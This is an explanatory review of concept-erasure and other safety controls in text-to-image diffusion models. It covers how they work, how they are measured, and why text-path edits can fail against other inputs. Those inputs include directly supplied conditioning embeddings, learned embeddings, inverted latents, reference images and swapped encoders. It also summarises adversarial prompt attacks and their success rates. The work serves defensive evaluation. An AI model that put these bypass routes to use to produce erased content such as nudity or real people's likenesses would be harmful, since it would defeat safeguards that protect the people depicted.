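# Safety controls on the text input of image generators and how far they hold for other inputs

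## How image generators are assembled and where safety controls sit

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known families include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. These systems learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, and in doing so they learn to produce sexual imagery, the faces of real people and the styles of particular artists. Developers and outside researchers have built controls to limit such output. Many of these controls are forms of concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content.

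A large share of these safeguards are text-path controls, which act on the prompt or on the parts of the model that process it. But current image generators also accept other kinds of input. Whether a text-path control still works when content arrives through one of those depends on how the generator's parts are connected.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, the model used in most erasure research, is based on latent diffusion, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

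The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. Each entry is a token embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. A text encoder then processes the token embeddings together, so that each position takes on information from its context. In Stable Diffusion, this encoder is usually the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its output is the conditioning embedding, which has one vector per token position and steers the image. Papers often call both kinds "text embeddings", which obscures the fact that a new token embedding supplied by a user still passes through the text encoder, while a user-supplied conditioning embedding bypasses it.

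Generation starts from noise and happens entirely in a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the image. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses images into latents and can expand a latent back into an image. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

The network that does the work is the denoiser, in Stable Diffusion a U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again). In training, it receives the latent of a real picture with random noise ε mixed in, plus the caption's conditioning embedding c, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

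‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t and θ stands for the denoiser's weights. To generate, the system starts from pure noise z_T and removes a part of the predicted noise at each step.

The text enters through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, with Q = W_Q·φ(z_t), K = W_K·c, V = W_V·c

Here φ(z_t) is the U-Net's current representation of the image, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The layer computes a query Q for each position in the image grid and compares it with the keys K, one for each text token. Each position then receives a mixture of the values V, weighted by how well the keys match its query. Only two matrices in the layer, W_K and W_V, multiply the text embeddings, so they are a small and convenient target for an edit.

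One more device strengthens the prompt's grip. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one at random during training. At each generation step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε_θ(z_t, c) − w·ε_θ(z_t, ∅)

The symbol ∅ is the empty condition, and w sets the guidance strength. At w = 0, the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. At w = 4, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is multiplied by five, which pushes the image more strongly towards the prompt but reduces variety. Some later papers use a single scale, α = 1 + w.

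After the last denoising step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) write the whole process as SD(y) = D(Φ̃(z_T, E(y))), where y is the prompt, E the text encoder, Φ̃ the guided denoiser and D the decoder. The prompt enters only through E, while the starting noise z_T goes directly into the denoiser.

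### What changed with transformer models

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, replaced the U-Net of Stable Diffusion with a transformer and dropped the separate cross-attention layers. Their model, Stable Diffusion 3, puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and runs attention over all of them together. With X_T for the text tokens and X_I for the image tokens, the queries become

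Q = Concat(X_T·W_Q^T, X_I·W_Q^I)

and the keys and values follow the same pattern. In the U-Net the conditioning embedding stays fixed while the image changes around it. Under joint attention information flows both ways, and the text vectors themselves change from block to block in response to the image. *TIDE* (2026) describes this as the architecture of most current leading models.

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes FLUX.1 as having early blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 blocks that apply the same weights to both. An edit designed for matrices that multiply only text has a fairly close counterpart in the early blocks but none in the later ones, where any change to the weights also alters how the model processes the image. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a second survey of erasure, mistakenly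 calls Flux models attention-free. FLUX.1 lacks separate cross-attention layers, but it mixes text and image through attention over their joined sequence, so a reader who relied on the survey's description would look for the text in the wrong place.

Text encoders have changed too. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, two CLIP models and a language model called T5, and can generate images with any subset of them. Separately, it uses a coarse summary of the prompt to rescale the activations in every block. Editing one encoder therefore affects only part of the text signal. More recent designs mostly return to a single, much larger encoder. *DiTailed* (2026) contrasts the CLIP and T5 pairing in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux with the vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) in Qwen-Image. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) uses a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters,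 and *SeFi-Image* (2026) combines the outputs of several layers of such a model into one conditioning signal. Most published encoder edits modify CLIP, and these newer systems have no CLIP text encoder to replace with an edited one.

### Inputs other than the prompt

A learned embedding is a token embedding fitted to a few example pictures rather than taken from the vocabulary. The technique, textual inversion, comes from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), which describes the result as a new pseudo-word that can be used in an ordinary sentence. It enters before the text encoder, so it follows the same path as ordinary text, but a list of forbidden words won't match it because it isn't a dictionary word.

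An image prompt is a picture that the model receives as conditioning. According to *ToDoPro* (2026), older systems take in such pictures through dedicated encoders or adapters, while newer general-purpose models place reference, text and image tokens in one sequence. FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the newer models, uses its autoencoder to turn the reference picture into tokens and appends them to the image tokens, so the picture bypasses the text encoder. In *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026), the reference enters the model twice, first as autoencoder tokens and again through the vision-language encoder alongside the instruction. A control on the vision-language encoder would cover only the second copy. In *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, an agent looks at reference pictures while it plans the prompt, and only text reaches the denoiser.

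The starting latent is normally random noise. A user with enough access can instead supply an inverted latent, a noise pattern computed from an existing picture so that generation tends to reproduce that picture. In Kim and Qi's formula, the inverted latent replaces z_T and the text term is unchanged.

Adapters and replacement encoders alter the model itself. An adapter is a small set of added weights, commonly LoRA (low-rank adaptation). WeAgent-MMGenEdit, for instance, froze the original denoiser and trained only LoRA weights inside it to teach it a new editing skill. A replacement encoder is a different text encoder used in place of the one that shipped with the model. Kim and Qi consider it an advantage of editing CLIP that a cleaned encoder can be moved into any model that still relies on CLIP. The same modularity means that an edited encoder can also be removed.

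### Where the controls sit

Developers can apply the earliest safety control by filtering the training data. Unlike the controls described below, this limits what the model learns. Esser and colleagues used detection models to find and remove explicit images before large-scale training. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists a filter for inappropriate content in the first of its six data stages. The MOSS-Image developers filtered more sparingly to preserve broad visual coverage. They removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures, which cut their corpus from about 5 billion to 3 billion images, and otherwise relied on whatever checks the source collections had already applied. Their examples of what to keep and label are watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage.

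Prompt filters, the next control, block or rewrite a request before generation starts. Kim and Qi describe two that use language models. ORES rewrites risky prompts into safe ones, and GuardT2I flags prompts crafted to evade safeguards. Two current systems, Qwen-Image-2.0 and MOSS-Image, use a language model to expand short requests into long, detailed prompts, so a filter placed before that step checks a different text from the one the encoder receives.

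An encoder edit retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The edited encoder E′ should give the forbidden prompt roughly the embedding that the original encoder E gives a harmless prompt, E′(y_erase) ≈ E(y_target), so that "Van Gogh" is encoded as, say, "artist". Some methods get a similar effect without changing any weights. SAFREE adjusts the embeddings of each prompt, so it is also a text-path control.

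A projection edit changes the cross-attention matrices that multiply the conditioning embedding. For each such matrix it looks for new weights W that minimise

‖W·c_erase − W₀·c_target‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The problem is least squares, so a computer can solve it directly, with no training run. Many matrices satisfy the equation for a single concept, and the methods add penalty terms to pick one that disturbs other concepts as little as possible. Unified Concept Editing works this way on several concepts at once, and MACE, which combines such edits with adapters, removes up to 100.

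Denoiser edits go deeper, into weights that do more than read text. The usual recipe fine-tunes the denoiser until its noise prediction for the forbidden prompt matches the original model's prediction for a harmless one:

‖Φ_θ(z_t, c_erase) − Φ₀(z_t, c_target)‖²

ESD, one of the best-known methods, has one version that changes cross-attention weights and another that changes the rest, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which kind of control a study tested. Other methods prune the neurons that respond most to the concept. The recipe above uses text on both sides. The weights it changes lie outside the text path, but the training examples still reach them through a prompt.

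Controls that act during generation change the guidance formula and leave the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, modifies the guided prediction at each step to steer the image away from unsafe concepts. These controls are harder to apply to models trained to build guidance into their weights, a process called guidance distillation. The downloadable version of FLUX.1 Kontext was trained this way, so it no longer outputs separately the two predictions that such a control would recombine.

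The output classifier comes last. It inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it detects forbidden content. Because it works on pixels, it applies regardless of which input the content came from. Xie and colleagues note that service providers often use such filters, but object that users can get around them and that the filters offer little control over meaning.

The same survey grades the erasure methods by depth. Edits at the text encoder are light and easy to transfer but sensitive to paraphrase, while edits in the U-Net suppress concepts more strongly but need more computation and do more harm to general image quality. The grades are reasonable as a rough guide, but they are verbal judgments and not very consistent. For example, fine-tuning the U-Net with a loss function is rated moderately effective in one table and highly effective in the next.

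### Three levels of access

How much the placement of safety controls matters depends on which parts of the system the user can access. At the first level of access, a user can only send prompts. The operator runs everything else and can filter the prompts, the generated images, or both.

At the second level, a service accepts inputs besides text, such as reference images, but keeps the model on its own machines. This is now common. Every version of FLUX.2, for example, accepts up to ten reference images at once, and the hosted version called [flex] also lets the user set the number of steps and the guidance scale. The operator still controls the weights and can inspect inputs and outputs.

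At the third level, the user has the weights. For example, people can download Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, and run it on their own hardware. Prompt filters, guidance-based controls and output classifiers are software around the model, and whoever runs it decides whether to keep them. Changes the developer made to the weights or the training data still affect the downloaded model, at least until someone modifies it.

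Kim and Qi divide attacks more coarsely, into those with and without access to the denoiser, and call such access rare in real-world scenarios. That is fair for hosted products, but every user of an open-weight model has this access, and Black Forest Labs describes its earlier FLUX.1 [dev] as the most popular open image model in the world. The "without access" group also combines methods that change only a prompt's wording with methods that manipulate embeddings, which many prompt-only services would not accept. It is hard to judge what a result at one level implies for another without knowing which inputs the test used.

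### What the tests measure

Two numbers recur throughout this literature. The concept reproduction rate is the share of generated images in which a detector finds the erased concept:

(1/N) · Σ 1[f(G(u_i)) = c_erase]

G is the edited model, u_i is the i-th test input, f is the detector, and the bracket equals 1 when the detector reports the concept and 0 otherwise. Both surveys give this formula for prompts and call it the "erasure success rate". They note that lower is better, but the name suggests the opposite, so tables of these rates are easy to misread. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs (inputs built to defeat the control) that still yield the blocked concept.

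The attack success rate depends heavily on how many images a test generates per input. If a model shows the concept in 5% of images, the rate is 5% with one image per input. If the test instead generates ten independent images per input and counts a success when any of them shows the concept, the rate for the same model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The detector's errors also affect both numbers. The detector is usually a pretrained image classifier, which can miss a concept that is small, partly hidden or drawn in an unfamiliar style, and a nudity detector will not detect violence. Erasure may make these errors worse because it changes the images being classified. Some methods deliberately train the model to produce degraded images for a forbidden prompt, and Xie and colleagues report that SafeGen, a control against sexual imagery, can blur its outputs too much. In an invented example, 20%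 of images contain the concept, and the detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so the measured rate is 15.6%. If an edit to the model leaves the concept in the same 20% of images but distorts it enough that the detector catches only 35% of them, the measured rate drops to 8.6%, even though a person might still recognise the concept in every one.

A low reproduction rate can also occur because the model has become worse at generating images in general. Careful studies therefore also test unrelated prompts, commonly using Fréchet Inception Distance to measure image quality and CLIP score to measure how well the images match the prompts. They also run the unedited model on the inputs used to test the control. Without that baseline, a reproduction rate of 10% could mean that the control removed most of the concept or that the inputs rarely produced it even in the unedited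 model.

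## What an edit to the text path can guarantee in principle

Some limits of a text-path control follow from how the generator's parts connect, and a reader can work them out on paper before anyone generates a picture. Write the finished image as

x = G_θ(c, z_T, r)

where c is the conditioning embedding, z_T is the starting latent, r stands for any other conditioning, such as a reference picture, and θ is the denoiser's weights. For an ordinary prompt y, c = E(y).

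### The argument, premise by premise

The denoiser receives c rather than the words of the prompt, so the same c, z_T and r lead to the same picture however c was produced. In Stable Diffusion 3, this holds only if c includes the coarse prompt summary as well as the token vectors. If a vision-language encoder also reads the reference picture, part of r passes through the encoder, so an encoder edit may affect that part of r.

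An encoder edit replaces E with E′ and leaves θ unchanged. A forbidden prompt y_t then produces G_θ(E′(y_t), z_T, r) instead of G_θ(E(y_t), z_T, r). If the old embedding c_t = E(y_t) reaches the denoiser by a route that avoids E′, it still produces the picture the unedited model would have made, because G_θ is the same.

The remaining premise is that such a route exists, or that z_T or r can carry the concept without c. Whether this is true depends on the user's level of access.

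Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, start from the same structure but use it to argue for encoder edits. Their method retrains the text encoder until a second network can't tell its embeddings of forbidden prompts from its embeddings of harmless ones. They treat everything after the encoder as a frozen function G and define

h*(z) = E[φ(G(z))]

where φ equals 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and E[·] is the average over random noise. So h*(z) is the probability that the embedding z yields the concept. Because G never changes, h* never changes either. Training moves the forbidden prompts to embeddings where h* is low, and the embeddings where h* is high stay exactly as they were.

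From this they prove a bound. Let R_c be the probability that the edited model draws the concept for prompts that ask for it, and R_n the same probability for harmless prompts. Then

R_c ≤ R_n + ½·d_H

Here d_H measures how well the best classifier in a family H can separate the edited encoder's embeddings of the two kinds of prompt. It is 0 if no classifier in H beats chance and 2 if one separates them perfectly. If the best classifier is right 55% of the time on an even mix, d_H is 0.2, and the bound allows the concept to appear in up to ten more images per hundred than it does with harmless prompts.

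The bound is correct, but its coverage is limited. R_c is an average over a chosen distribution of prompts, all of which pass through the edited encoder, so it doesn't measure what happens with an embedding from elsewhere and is a poor guide to an unusual prompt. The bound also requires the family H to include classifiers that can track h*, the outcome of a whole denoising run. Farashah and colleagues measured separability with a linear classifier on averaged token vectors. The two kinds of prompt were harder for it to separate after the edit, but a denoiser could still pick up differences that such a simple classifier misses.

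One of their own experiments indicates how much information about a concept an unchanged denoiser can still use. They retrained the encoder to align only the words that name the concept, leaving the other words in each prompt alone. Attacks from MMA, a set of adversarial prompts, succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every word. Self-attention inside the encoder had spread information about the concept to neighbouring words, and the denoiser used it.

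### Before or after the encoder

The cases turn on where an input enters. A learned embedding enters before the encoder. If v* is the learned vector among ordinary token embeddings v_1 to v_n, the denoiser receives

c = E′(v_1, …, v*, …, v_n)

The edited encoder E′ processes v* like any other token and may well map it to a harmless encoding. This isn't guaranteed, because the developer trained E′ on dictionary words and v* can take values that no dictionary word has. When the user supplies c directly, E′ never runs, so the edit has no effect.

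Supplying an embedding this way is common in image editing. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) describes computing an edit direction Δc in advance and adding it to the encoder's output c, so that c_edit = c + Δc. The denoiser takes the resulting vector as input even though no prompt produced it.

Other conditioning can avoid the text weights as well as the encoder. The editing model in *AnyEdit* (2024) gives image features their own key and value matrices and adds the two attention results together:

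Z = Attention(Q, K, V) + Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The text supplies K and V, and the picture supplies K′ and V′. An encoder edit changes the input to the first term, and a projection edit changes the matrices that compute that term. Neither edit changes K′ or V′. The text still has some indirect influence on the second term through Q, which depends on the image generated so far, but neither edit blocks the picture's own contribution.

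### A worked example

A toy model illustrates the difference between the two kinds of edit. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the strength of the concept in the picture is their weighted sum, with weights W = (0, 1, 1). The forbidden concept has the embedding e_t = (0, 1, 0), so W·e_t = 1. A neutral stand-in has the embedding e_n = (1, 0, 0), so W·e_n = 0.

An encoder edit maps the forbidden prompt to e_n, so the response to that prompt falls to 0. The edit leaves W at (0, 1, 1), so supplying e_t directly still produces a response of 1.

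A projection edit changes the weights:

W′ = W + (W e_n − W e_t) e_tᵀ / |e_t|²

The bracket is 0 − 1 = −1 and |e_t|² is 1, so W′ = (0, 1, 1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1). The response to e_t is now 0, regardless of where e_t came from. But the concept also had a second direction, (0, 0, 1), and the edit did not change the response to it.

| What the user supplies | Unedited model | Encoder edit | Projection edit |
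|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e_t, directly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any embedding v, the projection edit changes the response by (W e_n − W e_t)(e_t·v)/|e_t|², which is proportional to the overlap between v and e_t. The edit therefore somewhat degrades the response to any harmless concept that overlaps with the forbidden one, and it has no effect on a harmful embedding orthogonal to e_t.

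### The published objective

The formula in the example is a simplified version of Unified Concept Editing, or UCE. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for weights W that minimise

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

E is the set of concepts to edit, P is the set to preserve, and W₀ is the original matrix. For erasure the target v_i* is W₀ applied to a replacement concept, such as "art" for a named artist. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

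W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, so the method adds the coordinate axes to the preserved set. With one erased concept, nothing else to preserve and a weight λ on the axes, the solution is the toy formula with |e_t|² + λ in the denominator. At λ = 0.1, the toy model keeps a response of about 0.09 to e_t. The published edit therefore doesn't fully erase even the exact embedding it targets, and the compromise between erasing and preserving gets worse as the list grows. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 for the unedited model to 30.1 after erasing 100 artists and 21.1 after erasing 500.

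*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the compromise on the preserved side. It requires the change in the weights to be exactly zero on every preserved embedding, then finds the smallest such change that erases the target. If the preserved list is empty, the solution is the toy formula. Adding a preserved concept can alter responses elsewhere in the space. If the toy model must keep its response to (0, 1, 1), the solution becomes W′ = (0, 0, 2). The target's response is still 0, but the response along the neglected direction has doubled. Real embeddings have more room because they have hundreds of dimensions, but some of this tension remains wherever a preserved concept overlaps with an erased one.

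Preservation is also less exact in practice than in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to positional information and self-attention in the text encoder, which make a word's vector in a real prompt differ from the vector used to compute the edit. The same mismatch affects erasure. A projection edit is most reliable for the exact embedding in its list, and its effect on the same word in another sentence depends on how far the word's vector is from the listed one.

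UCE is harder to apply to newer architectures. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline because it can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections. FLUX has none, and its text vectors change from block to block, so the later blocks have no fixed e_t to put into the formula. For FLUX, Zhang and colleagues applied both UCE and their own method to the embedding layers of the text encoders. A classifier recognised the target objects in 90.6% of images from the original model, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after their own method.

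Those are good results on prompts, but moving the edit also changes what it can guarantee. In Stable Diffusion, UCE changes how the denoiser responds to an embedding from any source. The FLUX version in this experiment has the same name and algebra, but it is in effect an encoder edit and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

### Whether the concept is also stored outside the encoder

If the encoder held everything the model knows about a concept's appearance, editing the encoder could remove the concept, and no other input could produce it. But the denoiser probably holds some of this knowledge too. Classifier-free guidance requires training the denoiser both with and without captions, so it learned from any forbidden pictures in the data even when no text came with them. Researchers have also tried to locate concepts experimentally, but their results are harder to interpret.

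The early work used causal tracing, a technique borrowed from research on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran Stable Diffusion three times on each caption. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the token embeddings of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the caption. In the third, they kept the noise but copied one layer's activations from the normal run. If this restored the subject, they counted that layer as a cause.

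In the text encoder, the only causal layer for objects, styles, colours and actions was the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token. In the U-Net, the causal layers were spread across many self-attention and residual layers and differed by attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. Most cross-attention layers had little effect.

Copying the first layer's activations repairs the subject before the rest of the encoder processes it, so the compact result identifies a bottleneck between the word and the picture. It doesn't show that the encoder stores what a Van Gogh looks like. Later papers, including TEA, cite the result as a reason to edit the encoder, but an encoder edit leaves the scattered causes in the U-Net in place.

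Other work on the encoder points to different layers. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, erased concepts in under ten seconds by training mainly the encoder's feed-forward layers, and they suggest that these layers hold most of its knowledge. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) updates only the first block but measures the erasure at the last. Breaking the text path at any layer stops what passes through it, so a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the concept is stored there. Fuchi and Takagi describe erasure as a large drop in text-image alignment for chosen concepts, which is an accurate account of an encoder edit and a weaker claim than the word "erasing" in their title.

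Causal tracing also failed to generalise. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated it on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two text encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They found no single causal layer in the text encoders of either model. They concluded that such a layer appears only when CLIP is the only text encoder, which is not the case in most current systems.

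Their replacement method, LocoGen, gives a neutral prompt to a few adjacent cross-attention layers and the original prompt to all the others. In SDXL, changing the prompt for three of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to control style, and changing it for five controlled objects. This can be consistent with the earlier finding about cross-attention because causal tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient to bring a concept back, while LocoGen tests whether the picture loses the concept when a few layers go without it. In DeepFloyd, even the locations found this way were unstable, and the layers that controlled the British monarch differed from those for the US president.

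Studies of newer architectures follow LocoGen's approach. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) scored each block by how much a concept's words contribute to the image through attention, then gave neutral text to the highest-scoring blocks to see whether the concept disappeared. In SANA, concepts were concentrated in a few blocks. In PixArt-α, they were more spread out. Replacing the text in four of its 28 blocks removed about 80% of the artistic styles, but removing Van Gogh's style took about twelve. In FLUX, copyrighted characters and celebrities were more concentrated than animals.

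The most recent of these studies, *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examines autoregressive models, which build a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. It found that a concept's influence runs through a small set of combinations of layer, scale and image position, and takes hold at coarse scales. When the researchers gave neutral text to the top 5% of these combinations in Infinity-8B, nudity detections over 4,703 prompts fell from 211 to 55. They say the intervention leaves the rest of the scene intact, but their measure of image quality, Fréchet Inception Distance, worsened from 29.3 to 52.4.

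These studies don't find a stable location for a concept inside the model. The location varies with the model, the type of concept and sometimes the prompt. The newer methods score attention to the words of a prompt, so they map only where text acts on the image. They can't locate a concept that enters through a reference picture or a starting latent, because there are no words to score. The studies show that much of the process of turning a prompt into a recognisable subject happens inside the image generator, which is consistent with the premise, but they don't trace how the same weights respond to other inputs. They also don't establish whether an edited model has lost a concept or merely avoids it.

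### What only experiments can settle

The algebra shows that some embeddings, including c_t, still work after an encoder edit. The risk depends on who can supply such an embedding and how. Anyone with the original encoder can compute c_t, and for open models that encoder is usually public. On a service that accepts only text, c_t is harmless unless some prompt still makes E′ produce it or an embedding close to it.

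The formula includes the starting latent and image prompts as inputs that an encoder edit doesn't act on, but it doesn't specify how strongly they affect the picture. An inverted latent might dominate the picture, or guidance towards neutral text might pull the picture away from it over many steps. An adapter might pass on a person's face but lose a painter's brushwork. Learned embeddings are the least predictable, because the edited encoder processes them and the outcome depends on how its training on ordinary words carries over to a vector that isn't the embedding of an ordinary word.

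## Tests that use text prompts only

The case for text-path controls is strongest on a service that accepts only prompts, because every request passes through the edited encoder. Tests with ordinary and adversarial prompts measure the main risk on such a service. Encoder edits have done very well in these tests, often better than edits to the denoiser and with less harm to unrelated images.

### SafeText

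Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrained the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using the denoiser at all. They took 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a website where users share prompts, and defined two loss terms. With E for the original encoder and E′ for the retrained one, the terms are

L_u = mean over safe prompts of d_u(E′(y), E(y))

L_e = mean over unsafe prompts of d_e(E′(y), E(y))

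Training minimises L_u − λ·L_e, which keeps the embeddings of safe prompts close to where they were and moves those of unsafe prompts away. The weight λ sets the balance between these two aims and is 0.2 in the main experiments. The distance used for safe prompts, d_u, is Euclidean, and the one used for unsafe prompts, d_e, is the negative of the absolute cosine similarity, so d_e is greatest when the new embedding is at right angles to the old one.

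The loss doesn't specify where an unsafe prompt's embedding should end up, so the method depends on the denoiser producing something harmless in most other directions. Hu and colleagues found support for this by altering embeddings directly. Rotating the embeddings of unsafe prompts without changing their length reduced exposed body parts in the images by 99.3%. A change of the same size that lengthened the embeddings without rotating them reduced exposed body parts by only 35.7%.

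Each control's score was its removal rate. For each unsafe prompt, the original and edited models started from the same noise, and NudeNet, a nudity detector, counted the exposed body parts in each picture. If n is the count for the original model and n′ the count for the edited one, the removal rate is 1 minus the average of n′/n. A drop from four exposed parts to one counts as 75% removal although the picture still shows nudity, so a removal rate of 0.99 doesn't mean an attack success rate of 1%.

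| Control | Removal, four ordinary prompt sets | Removal, three adversarial sets | LPIPS, safe prompts | FID, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | 0.639–0.780 | 0.545–0.787 | 0.640–0.669 | 60.2–74.3 |
| ESD | 0.796–0.867 | 0.684–0.851 | 0.502–0.510 | 47.2–56.0 |
| SafeGen | 0.886–0.979 | 0.951–0.986 | 0.581–0.620 | 54.5–67.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.888–0.972 | 0.925–0.997 | 0.512–0.669 | 48.6–84.3 |
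| SafeText | 0.987–0.994 | 0.984–1.000 | 0.206–0.218 | 28.4–32.4 |

In this comparison, ESD and SafeGen change the denoiser, and AdvUnlearn is an earlier encoder edit. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and identical pictures score 0. Both LPIPS and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compare the edited model's images with the original model's, so an edit scores better the less it changes the images, which is also the goal of training with L_u. By this standard, SafeText leads in every column, with a large gap in LPIPS.

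The comparison with filtered training data doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Hu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for that row, a separate model with a different text encoder, so its pictures would differ from those of version 1.4 even if its developers had filtered nothing.

The adversarial sets also favour encoder edits somewhat. Two of the three attacks, Ring-A-Bell and MMA, use a stand-in encoder to design their prompts, which a retrained encoder processes differently. The third, SneakyPrompt, adapts its prompts to each edited model. SafeText's removal rate was lowest against SneakyPrompt, but still 0.984. On five other models, including SDXL with its two encoders, the rate was at least 0.90.

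### AdvUnlearn and the choice of what to train

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed adversarial prompts more directly in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Their method, AdvUnlearn, uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification in which developers train a model on inputs built to fool it.

It alternates between two problems. The inner one holds the model fixed and searches for an altered prompt c* that brings the forbidden concept back. The outer one holds c* fixed and changes the weights θ to minimise

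ℓ_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · mean ‖ε_θ(z_t, c̃) − ε_0(z_t, c̃)‖²

The first term is the training loss of ESD, which pushes the noise prediction for c* away from the concept. In the second term, c̃ is a harmless prompt and ε_0 is the original model's prediction, so the term penalises changes to how the model handles ordinary requests. The harmless prompts come from a "retain set" of 243 simple descriptions of objects. A language model removed any related to the forbidden concept.

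The second term was necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained the U-Net adversarially without it, attack success fell from 73.24% for plain ESD to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48. FID here compares generated images with real photographs, so these values aren't comparable with SafeText's.

They then tested where to apply the training. They attacked the edited model with UnlearnDiffAtk, which has full access to the model and searches for changes to the prompt.

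| Method | Part trained | Attack success, nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The last two rows are the best direct evidence for placing a control in the encoder, because the method and the attack are the same and the image quality is nearly equal. ESD on the encoder had a much lower attack success rate, but its FID shows that it ruined the model for ordinary use. The encoder version of AdvUnlearn did less damage, but its images matched their prompts less closely, which FID doesn't measure. Its CLIP score was 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net.

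The attack in this test could change only the prompt, so every attempt passed through the encoder weights that AdvUnlearn had trained to resist it. The result shows that the encoder is a good place to stop text attacks, but not that the concept is gone from the model. In the same paper, an attack with learned embeddings succeeded more often than any text attack.

AdvUnlearn also did well on other concepts, with attacks succeeding 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. Training only the first layer of the encoder was enough for styles and objects. For nudity, the early layers alone gave too little protection, and robustness improved as the researchers trained more layers. They had cited causal tracing, which pointed to the first layer, as a reason to edit the encoder. But a layer that is enough to control the image under ordinary prompts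 may not be enough when someone is searching for prompts that evade the control.

### Controls from 2025 and 2026

More recent encoder edits lower attack success about as much as AdvUnlearn with far less training. TEA, which trains the encoder against a second network, doesn't need to search for adversarial prompts during training. Farashah and colleagues trained it on 250 pairs of prompts in about five seconds, while AdvUnlearn took roughly 15 hours. On three sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, average attack success was 92.58% for the original model, 1.38% for AdvUnlearn, 1.18% for a 2025 encoder edit called DES, and 1.14% for TEA.

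The differences among the three edits are too small to matter. TEA's advantage is that it preserves more of the original model's performance. Its CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 30.72, close to the original model's 31.45 and above AdvUnlearn's 29.17. In a separate test that erased one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's images of that person, so part of its apparent success came from images with no face. TEA's images contained a face at least 96.8% of the time.

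Edits outside the text encoder can also achieve a low rate on a fixed set of prompts. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser, reached 3.10% on the same three sets. But it was clearly weaker than AdvUnlearn and TEA when attackers could adapt to the edited model. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE, 6% against AdvUnlearn and 4% against TEA. Each figure comes from 50 images, so AdvUnlearn and TEA differ by only one image.

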